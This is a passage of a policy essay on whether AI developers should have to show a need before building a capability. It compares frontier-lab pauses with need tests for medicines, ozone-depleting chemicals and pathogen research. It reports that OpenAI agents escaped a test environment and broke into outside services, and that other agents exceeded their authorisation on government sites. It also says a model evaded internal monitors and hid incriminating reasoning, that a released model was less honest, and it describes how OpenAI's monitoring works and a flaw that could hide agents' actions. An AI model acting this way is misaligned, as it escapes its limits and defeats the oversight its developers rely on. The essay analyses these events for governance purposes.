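Lifland's first choice is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Developers would not build dangerously capable systems until they knew with high confidence how to do so safely. This is the strictest of the proposals for slowing down, but it still sets a safety test, and his argument would give developers who passed it no reason to leave the capability unbuilt.

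### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want frontier developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

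Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This challenges part of the usual case for building, because developers often treat alignment as the main condition for going ahead. If Altman and Brockman are right, a developer could make a system that did what its makers intended and still have a reason not to make it much more intelligent.

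They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd for the head of a leading AI company to worry about the pace as though somebody else were setting it. OpenAI does at least commit in the statement to giving up the goal if superintelligence would take control away from people. But if OpenAI believed it could keep control, it would not have to ask whether anyone needed superintelligence.

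Altman and Brockman come closer to the question of need when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't explain how society would decide. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that they don't specify the first limit, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

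#### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure that a shared limit needs. During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a better model has a lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten tokens.

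Pachocki proposed this measure in November and published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5, even though they give competitors a clearer idea of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a METR employee who is unsure about perplexity but thinks it is much better than measuring compute alone. A limit on compute would miss improvements in efficiency, which are a large part of what automated research produces.

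Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's results too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

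Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If frontier companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity could at best halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers under a real cap would put more money into the kinds of training it didn't cover.

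This is a serious gap for self-improvement. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which is a condition on how they pursue the goal, and OpenAI's test of whether people can still monitor a model serves a similar purpose. Perplexity can't show whether a developer meets either condition. It can't even show how good a model is at research, because developers calculate it before reinforcement learning, and a company could then train the same base model into a far better AI researcher without changing that score.

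## What makes developers stop, delay or drop a capability

Waiting periods and shared limits are mostly still proposals, but organisations already stop AI projects, often for reasons that have little to do with danger. Chappidi and Singh collected those reasons from about 160 academic papers, industry reports, news articles and other sources, and sorted them into six categories:

- **Ethical concerns:** The system might discriminate, invade people's privacy, spread false information, take away jobs or help someone do harm.
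- **Stakeholder feedback:** Employees, users, activists or the people whose data the system uses object to it, and the objection itself changes the decision.
- **Development problems:** The team can't get or label the data, can't measure what it wants to predict, or builds a model that doesn't work well enough.
- **Organisational dynamics:** Priorities change, no senior manager backs the project, or customers don't want it.
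- **Resource constraints:** The organisation lacks the money, time, expertise or computing power, or finds it cheaper to buy a system.
- **Legal concerns:** A regulation forbids the system or makes it expensive to run, or the organisation fears lawsuits.

These reasons often overlap. In Italy, for example, the developers of an algorithm for moving teachers between schools lacked the expertise to build it well, so nobody could evaluate it properly, and the project ended.

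Chappidi and Singh's six categories don't include one for lack of need. They file the two closest reasons under organisational dynamics: customers didn't want the system, or the project had no clear justification or scope.

### Public failures and quiet ones

Chappidi and Singh then looked for real cases in two places. One was a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal" in its records of how organisations had responded, and removed cases where the system had come back or had never used AI. This left 91 abandonments between 2016 and 2025.

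They also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 respondents with relevant roles described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and five that their organisations had continued but that respondents thought should have been abandoned. Most cases had more than one reason.

| Reason | Incident cases (out of 91) | Survey cases (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
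| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |

The results differ so much because the two sources select different cases. A system usually enters the repository after someone has complained about it publicly, which seldom happens before people are using it. Organisations abandoned 85 per cent of the systems in the incident cases after deployment. Journalists and campaigners can find out that a system discriminates, but they rarely see its budget or training data.

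Survey respondents described their own organisations' projects, most of which ended before the public could hear of them. Only one respondent said their organisation abandoned the system at deployment. As insiders, respondents knew about missing data and overworked staff. They may also have found it easier to admit to a technical failure than to an ethical one.

So we can't use either column to estimate how often ethical concerns stop AI projects. The survey is probably the better guide to early decisions, but it covers only 17 cases, from volunteers recruited through professional networks.

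The survey column also combines 12 abandoned systems with five continued ones. Of the abandoned systems, 11 had development problems and three raised ethical concerns. Respondents reported no ethical concerns about the continued systems. One respondent had warned that a continued system for extracting details from leases might invent answers, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", whereas a need test would have started from the problem.

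Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. That may be why some teams acted on problems so late. Two teams' data lacked reliable answers to check their models against, but they abandoned the work only after they had started training. Another team, which wanted to identify risky labour practices, stopped while it was still defining the problem because it couldn't measure them.

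Many respondents also expected their organisation to return to the abandoned project if it had more time or staff. Three said it was cheaper or easier to outsource the work, including one whose organisation had tried to build its own language model. When a small company gives up for this reason, the capability still exists elsewhere, and the company may become a customer of a frontier developer.

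Johnson and colleagues studied 40 public cases for *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) and divided campaigns against an algorithm into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Chappidi and Singh point out that these cases involve actual or potential harm and mostly concern systems already in use, so they resemble the repository's cases more than the survey's. The phases explain well how outsiders get a harmful system withdrawn. But outsiders can't campaign against a model they don't know about, so the decision to stop an unreleased model at a frontier developer usually depends on staff.

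### Seven cases at large AI companies

A lack of money or expertise, which can end ordinary projects, is less likely to stop frontier developers because they have more of both than almost anyone else. Their best-known decisions to hold back a capability are mostly about risk.

| Case | What prompted it | Outcome | Test that did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Agents broke out of a test, and Astra might have reached the Critical level | Training resumed and OpenAI released Astra | Safety |
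| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Models and agents went beyond what OpenAI had authorised | Training resumed without internet access | Safety |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor | OpenAI dropped the release | Safety |
| AI research on breaking encryption | Companies made unexpectedly fast progress | Two companies restricted access to their findings | Safety |
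| OpenAI's Voice Engine | People could use it to impersonate others | OpenAI limited it to selected partners | Safety |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | Age checks were weak, and OpenAI had other priorities | OpenAI reportedly shelved it | Net benefit |
| AI that seems conscious | Microsoft AI's chief executive saw no good purpose in it | He ruled out building it | Need |

### How OpenAI paused, and how Astra came out

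Two events led OpenAI to slow down in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Altman attributed OpenAI's pause in training frontier models to a series of research results rather than a single event. He said capabilities had risen faster than expected and models had shown varying degrees of misalignment (杨, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, in Chinese). Pachocki admitted that OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do. The company hadn't used them in the test that led to the break-in because it had underestimated the system.

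After the break-in, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems.

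OpenAI used the time to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and extend its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing power it covers.

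The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI based that judgement partly on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI also gave each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did.

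These are large improvements, but Astra still gave way in about one attempt in twelve, so OpenAI also had to rely on filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the strongest cybersecurity abilities. The trap results are reassuring only if Astra didn't recognise the traps. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring during the pause, but the model it then released was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

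OpenAI answered that Astra had shown this mainly when instructed to, and that it broke security rules less often than Sol. That argument is reasonable in a safety test, where several imperfect protections can together reduce risk to an acceptable level. But OpenAI never made the release depend on showing that defenders needed a model this strong.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is good evidence that a frontier developer can slow down without a law or agreement requiring it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official described OpenAI's decision to tell the government about the delay as voluntary.

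### Pausing again, and dropping a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company had also paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed new kinds of failure, and it used those failures to write better tests.

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Both incidents may have contributed.

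This pause lasted about a week. OpenAI barred internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, the company fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

Outsiders have only partly checked such repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in an internal OpenAI system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

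OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. On this view, pausing is a normal part of developing more capable models. Anthropic similarly delayed its next pretraining run, though no incident prompted the delay.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra by cancelling the release of a finished model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports for the Wall Street Journal that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse on honesty and on staying within its authority, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

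Some of the same training may have produced both the model's strengths and its faults. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent gets more done but is also more likely to look for a way round a restriction.

In Chappidi and Singh's terms, OpenAI abandoned a system but continued to pursue persistent agents as a capability. It said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Seven weeks later, it had a safety report ready for GPT-6.2.

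### A government asks for a pause

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly tried to stop a line of research. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been warning the government privately since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

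The New York Times had reported the request two or three days earlier. It said the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The two companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards so that their models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks.

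This request concerned a research direction, so it came at an earlier stage than OpenAI's decisions about Astra. The public learned of it only through the press.

A pause would help if banks, governments and ordinary websites used it to replace vulnerable encryption. They can do this, but they need time, and some officials feared that China might steal the companies' work in the meantime. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her objection is strongest if other groups are close behind. If they are a year behind, a delay of even a few months could protect many systems.

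The request was a safety measure, but it wouldn't necessarily have ended the work, because a small team could have continued under NSA supervision. Whether anyone needs AI that breaks encryption is a separate question, and the NSA is not a neutral judge of it because it has its own uses for codebreaking.

### Voice Engine and a restricted release

OpenAI's Voice Engine, a real counterpart to the hypothetical feature that copies any voice, can imitate a person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI first developed it in late 2022 and was already using it for the preset voices in its products by March 2024. That month, the company announced that it would let a small group of partners try the copying ability but would not release it widely, because of the danger of misuse, including imitation in an election year.

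Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI added a hidden watermark to the generated audio. Doctors at one partner, a medical institute, used the tool to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They worked from a recording she had made for a school project. A year after the announcement, OpenAI still had not released the tool widely.

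A need test might also have allowed a version for clinics, as in the hypothetical case, since the patient had only an old recording. But OpenAI restricted the tool after asking who might misuse it. It described the trial as a way to help decide whether and how to release the technology more widely, so better protection against fraud could remove its reason for holding back.

OpenAI kept the restriction even though other companies were already selling voice copying and it could have argued that one more seller would add little risk.

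### Adult mode

In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He argued that OpenAI should treat adult users like adults. Its models could already write such text, so the company was mainly deciding what to permit and for whom.

OpenAI planned to launch its "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it while it improved its method of estimating users' ages. In March 2026, it postponed the launch again to work on features that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns about the effect of sexualised AI content on society.

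Several of Chappidi and Singh's categories apply here. OpenAI had a development problem with its age checks, its priorities changed, and people with influence over the company objected. Better age checks would have dealt with only the first. The decision looks most like a net-benefit test, in which the feature's value to some customers no longer seemed to outweigh the possible harm, the damage to the company's reputation and the work diverted from other products. But those last two concern OpenAI's own interests, and a test on behalf of society would also have to consider users' interests.

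### Microsoft AI refuses a purpose

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, that developers should not create "seemingly conscious AI". He meant a system that imitates the outward signs of consciousness so well that people believe it has experiences. He feared that people would become attached to such systems, lose touch with reality or campaign for the systems' rights. He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious.

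Suleyman thought developers could soon build such a system from abilities that already existed or were close, including fluent language, a long memory, an empathetic personality, goals of its own, and claims about its feelings. He proposed building useful companions that don't claim to have feelings or desires. A few months later, he said that Microsoft would not offer AI erotica and that other companies could.

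Of the seven cases, Suleyman's refusal comes closest to a need test. He named a purpose, helping people, and a less risky way to serve it. If a companion can help someone without pretending to suffer or be lonely, the pretence adds a danger and serves no important purpose. Safeguards would not change that conclusion, because he objected to the system's purpose. He also did not treat the likelihood that rivals would build it as a reason for Microsoft to build it too.

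The refusal probably costs Microsoft little, because the company earns most of its money from businesses, which have less use for an assistant that seems to have an inner life. The same refusal from a company that depended on subscriptions to AI companions would be better evidence of how strong a need test is.

The boundary is also hard to draw. Customers want memory, empathy and independent action for ordinary reasons, and Microsoft builds all three. Suleyman expected seemingly conscious AI to arise because someone engineered it, but some signs of it can appear unintentionally. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times journalist that it loved him, which Microsoft had not designed it to do. The company responded by limiting conversation length.

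A developer that adopted Suleyman's rule would therefore have to test for the appearance of consciousness and train it away, as well as refuse to aim for it. But if a future model did have experiences, training it to deny them could leave people with less evidence of them.

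## Fields that ask whether a technology is needed

Few organisations reject a technology because nobody needs it. Some governments, however, have formally assessed need, with a reviewer judging each application against a written standard. They have done this for medicines, ozone-depleting chemicals and experiments on viruses, in one case since the 1930s. Other rules look similar but test only whether there is a net benefit, not whether something safer would do.

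### Technology assessment and Collingridge's dilemma

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's wider effects, usually for lawmakers. The US Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because it wanted technical advice from outside the president's agencies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the work. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its staff set out options and their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress. They couldn't refuse a technology or require companies to prove anything to them.

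In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that anyone doing this work faces. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

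Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies that they could easily correct later, and to look for signs that they had made a mistake.

A need test avoids part of the dilemma because it relies less on predicting harm. Nobody in 1905 could have foreseen a century of traffic, but people could say what they wanted a car for and how else they could get there. But early on, people may not know what a technology is good for either. When physicists built the first laser in 1960, one of them joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers were later used in eye surgery and fibre-optic communication, but a reviewer who demanded an important purpose in 1960 would not have heard about either use.

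Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, is a way to influence a technology while designers are still working on it. Schot and Rip describe the approach in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997). Organisers bring the designers together with users, critics and other affected people, and repeat this as the design changes. In a later Dutch research programme on nanotechnology, researchers wrote scenarios about its use in food packaging and discussed them with companies and scientists. Starting this early deals with Collingridge's problem of timing, but the participants mostly discuss how to build something. They may well conclude that nobody should build it, but the method doesn't require the designers to show that it should be built.

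The five procedures below go further, because each requires somebody to make a case before the work goes ahead.

| Procedure | Question | Who has to make the case | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection in the UK | Do the benefits of a new kind of practice justify the harm to health? | The applicant, to a government minister | Net benefit |
| Norway's medicines law, until 1994 | Is the drug medically justified and needed, given those already on sale? | The manufacturer, to the medicines authority | Need |
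| Montreal Protocol exemptions | Is the use necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, with no feasible alternative? | A company to its government, which then applies to the other countries | Need |
| US framework for enhanced pathogens, 2017 | Do the benefits justify the risks, and could a safer method answer the same question as well? | Researchers and their funding agency, to a government review group | Net benefit and need |
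| SPICE stage gate, 2011 | Has the team dealt with safety, the law, possible uses and public views? | The research team, to an independent panel | Mainly safety and consultation |

### Radiation: more good than harm

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, bases its system on three principles. The first, justification, is that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm", according to its 2007 recommendations. The second, optimisation, is to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and the third is to limit individual doses. The order matters because a company can't make up for a pointless use of radiation by keeping the dose small.

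The commission requires only a positive net benefit and deliberately does not include a test of need. It regards the search for the best available alternative as beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities.

The UK made the principle law in the *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*. As amended, the regulations ban any new kind of practice that exposes people to radiation until the government finds it justified, apart from some transitional cases. To decide, the government weighs the practice's economic, social or other benefits against the harm it may do to people's health. In the original version, a class of practice was new if nobody had carried it out in the UK before 13 May 2000 and the government had not already found it justified.

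The burden of proof falls on new practices, while older ones can continue unless the government reviews them. Under a 2013 European directive, which the UK implemented before it left the European Union, governments must consider a review when new evidence appears about a practice's effects or about other techniques. Evidence of a better alternative can therefore count against an old practice.

In 2010, after the nuclear industry's trade association applied, the UK energy secretary found two new reactor designs justified because the benefits of secure, low-carbon electricity outweighed the small harm to health. Under the international principle of justification, a reactor can be justified even if it isn't better than a wind farm.

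The 2013 directive requires governments to ban the deliberate addition of radioactive substances to toys, jewellery, food and cosmetics. This rules out products like a 1930s French face cream that contained thorium and radium. The ban applies even to very low doses, because regulators have decided in advance that such products have no benefit worth any exposure.

French regulators went further with smoke detectors that contain a small radioactive source. These detectors save lives, so they would easily pass a net-benefit test. But detectors that use light can do the same job, and in 2011 France adopted rules to phase out the radioactive ones. In practice, France applied a need test, even though the general principle doesn't require one.

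Doctors also have to consider alternatives for each patient. Under the 2013 directive, a scan's benefit to the patient must outweigh its harm, taking into account techniques that use less radiation or none. In *Unjustified CT examinations in young patients* (2009), Oikarinen and colleagues checked how well doctors were meeting their duty to justify each scan. They reviewed 200 CT scans, which use X-rays, of patients under 35 in Finland and judged about 30 per cent of them unjustified. For scans of the lower back, the figure was 77 per cent. Magnetic resonance imaging, which uses no X-rays, could have replaced many of the scans.

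### Norway's need clause

Norway applied a need test to medicines for more than fifty years. Its 1928 drug law required companies to get approval before selling a manufactured medicine. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019), a history based on government archives, found that legislators worried more about useless, heavily advertised products than about dangerous ones. In 1938, parliament added a requirement that a drug be needed as well as medically justified, and it took effect in 1941.

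Under its medical need clause, Norway could reject a drug that was safe and effective. A new drug had to meet a need that existing drugs didn't, or meet a need better than they did, for instance at a lower price. *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016) describes the procedure. Officials first asked whether there was a medical need and stopped the evaluation if they found none. They compared promising drugs with those on the market and negotiated a price after approval. Each approval lasted five years, after which officials assessed the drug again. A doctor who wanted an unapproved drug for a patient could apply for a special licence, and officials seldom refused.

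Norwegian regulators were especially strict with antibiotics. By 1971, they had approved three cephalosporins, a family of drugs that companies were expanding rapidly. Over the following years, they rejected at least ten more for lack of need. A new cephalosporin had to be clearly better than every other antibiotic on sale in at least one situation. Reviewers usually thought an older penicillin was better. They also feared that doctors would overuse the new drugs and so help bacteria become resistant. One patient's treatment might not reveal this harm, but the need clause let officials act on it before doctors got into the habit of prescribing the drug.

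Norway had around 2,200 medicinal products on the market, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000. Between 1981 and 1983, Norway rejected about 40 per cent of applications, and its need clause played a part in 60 per cent of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. But the clause doesn't fully explain the short list. Other Nordic countries also had relatively few drugs, and Brooks and Geyer note that Sweden and Iceland rejected some as not "medically justified" even though neither had an explicit need clause.

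There is some evidence that the clause benefited patients. Norway never approved benoxaprofen or ticrynafen, two drugs that other countries withdrew because of their side effects. Several evaluations also found no significant delay in approving important drugs, probably because officials spent less time on unimportant ones. Supporters credit the clause with helping to keep antibiotic resistance low, and Hobæk and Lie find that it encouraged cautious prescribing. But it is hard to isolate the clause's effect, because the same doctors and officials also promoted restraint in textbooks, hospitals and medical journals.

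The short list also had a drawback: patients with unusual combinations of illnesses sometimes needed a drug that wasn't on it. In 1977, Norway granted 16,000 special licences for unapproved drugs. These drugs accounted for only 2.4 per cent of national spending on medicines that year, but as much as 20 per cent in some large regional hospitals. The system worked partly because companies were making those drugs for countries with looser rules. If every country had adopted the clause, Norwegian doctors might have had no such drugs to import.

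The law never defined need, and the health director deliberately kept it out of the guidelines so that officials could interpret it freely. Companies could not appeal against a decision on its medical merits. Officials once rejected a penicillin because there was "no need" for it, but offered to reconsider if the company lowered the price. A lower price can make a drug more useful to a health service, but leaving need undefined also gave officials great bargaining power. One of Brooks and Geyer's interviewees called the system a "dictatorship".

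Norway dropped the clause because of trade, not because it had failed. In 1992, it signed an agreement to join the European common market, whose rules allowed governments to judge a drug only on its quality, safety and efficacy. Norwegian negotiators fought hard to keep the state monopoly on alcohol sales and, according to several of Brooks and Geyer's interviewees, gave up control over medicines in return. Torbjørn Mork, the health director, argued publicly against the government's approach. Few doctors joined him, since they had taken little part in running the system.

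After Norway ended the clause in 1994, some experts expected the number of drugs to reach 3,000 to 4,000 within a few years, but the market grew steadily instead. Officials approved more near-copies of existing drugs. Prices still fell between 1994 and 2004, partly because of new price controls, and Norway continued to spend less on medicines than most rich countries. Brooks and Geyer explain that the decision about need had moved from drug approval to hospitals, which chose which drugs to stock, and to the state, which chose which to pay for. A drug that nobody needed could therefore be legal and still have few buyers.

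### Essential uses of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, governments first agreed on dates for ending production of the most harmful chemicals, then decided which uses deserved an exemption. Developed countries had to stop making halons, used in fire extinguishers, by the start of 1994, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the start of 1996.

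The United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25* sets out the standard that governments adopted in 1992 for deciding whether a use is essential. A use qualifies only if people's health or safety depends on it or it is "critical for the functioning of society", and if there are "no available technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may allow new production only after taking every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and only if existing and recycled stocks are not enough.

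This is the clearest need test of the five, because an applicant has to prove both the purpose and the lack of an alternative.

The *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009), from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), explains that a company must first persuade its own government to nominate the use. The nomination must list the alternatives the company investigated and explain why each was inadequate. An expert committee checks the evidence, sometimes by visiting a factory, and the panel reports before the countries vote at their annual meeting. The countries approve a specific quantity for a specific period. For most exemptions, experts review the quantity every year and the need every two years.

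Fire protection is important, but the countries almost immediately refused to allow new production of halons for it. In *Decision V/14*, they permitted none in developed countries for 1994. They reasoned that most applications had alternatives and that existing stocks could supply the rest. They reached the same conclusion for 1995.

By 2009, the panel had recommended exemptions for only a few uses, including asthma inhalers, laboratory work, one type of halon for fighting fires in Russia, and certain cleaning and bonding work on the Space Shuttle's rocket motors. It had not recommended one for servicing refrigerators. It also turned down some medical sprays that were not for asthma or similar lung disease, so a medical purpose was not enough by itself.

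Inhalers were the best-known exemption. CFCs pushed the medicine out of the can, and in the 1990s many patients had no good substitute. Manufacturers were using about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make around 500 million inhalers, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998). That is about 20 grams per inhaler. To keep the exemption, companies later had to show that they were developing CFC-free inhalers and seeking approval to sell them, so the need test also put pressure on them to replace CFCs.

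The first replacement for CFC inhalers of albuterol, a common asthma drug, reached US patients in 1996, according to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*. The CFC version left the US market at the end of 2008. *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), from APCTT, a United Nations technology centre for Asia and the Pacific, reports that the last CFC inhalers were due to disappear worldwide in 2016.

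US patients paid more for inhalers after the ban. Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes a study led by Anupam Jena, which found that the ban had removed the cheap generic inhalers and left only branded ones. Privately insured patients' own spending on albuterol rose by 81 per cent and they used slightly less of it, according to The Hospitalist's *Ban made inhalers 'expensive,' 'unaffordable'*. The researchers found no apparent effect on insured patients' hospital stays. Patients without insurance faced the full price, and an alternative that is economically feasible for a manufacturer can still be too expensive for them.

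Overall, the treaty has worked very well. According to a scientific assessment published by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, ozone will return to its 1980 level over most of the world by around 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066. The bans deserve more of the credit than the essential-use test, but the test allowed governments to adopt strict bans without cutting off patients. The test could not prevent cheating. Scientists later detected unexpected emissions of one banned CFC and traced at least half of them to one region.

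The same treaty set a looser test for methyl bromide, a pesticide, with a different result. Countries could claim a "critical use" if losing it would cause "significant market disruption" and no feasible alternative existed. In 2005, the first year after the ban in developed countries, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, many of them for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The amounts fell sharply over the next decade. The comparison is imperfect because growers may have had poorer alternatives than most halon users, but an industry can show market disruption much more easily than it can show that society depends on its product.

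European regulators are now considering applying the concept of essential use to other dangerous chemicals. Ineris, a French public institute that studies industrial risks, has examined how it could apply to PFAS, a large family of very long-lasting chemicals found in products such as waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Reviewers would have to judge thousands of uses, many of them small, whereas the Montreal panel dealt with a short list.

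### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011, two research groups announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic, but critics feared that a laboratory accident might start one.

Lipsitch and Galvani's *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) estimates the danger of such experiments. It uses a rate of two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, based on past accidents in US high-security laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years (100 laboratory-years) would have a chance of at least one infection of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Most such infections would not start a pandemic, but one that did could kill millions of people. The paper also lists safer ways to study flu,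 including experiments on parts of a virus that cannot spread on their own.

That October, the Obama administration paused federal funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The New York Times later reported that the pause had initially affected 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, eventually let ten of them continue.

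A 2017 framework replaced the pause. It required a group of government experts to review any work expected to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the health department could fund it. One condition was that the benefits to society justify the risks, which is a net-benefit test. Another was that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. The condition on alternatives is the second half of a need test, and the condition on benefits covers much of the first half.

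The result depends on how researchers word "the same question". Researchers who ask which mutations let H5N1 spread between ferrets may have to make such a virus, while those who ask how to prepare for a flu pandemic could monitor poultry farms, improve vaccines or study harmless strains. The phrase "equally efficacious" also favours the dangerous experiment, because a method that is far safer but slightly less informative doesn't count as an alternative.

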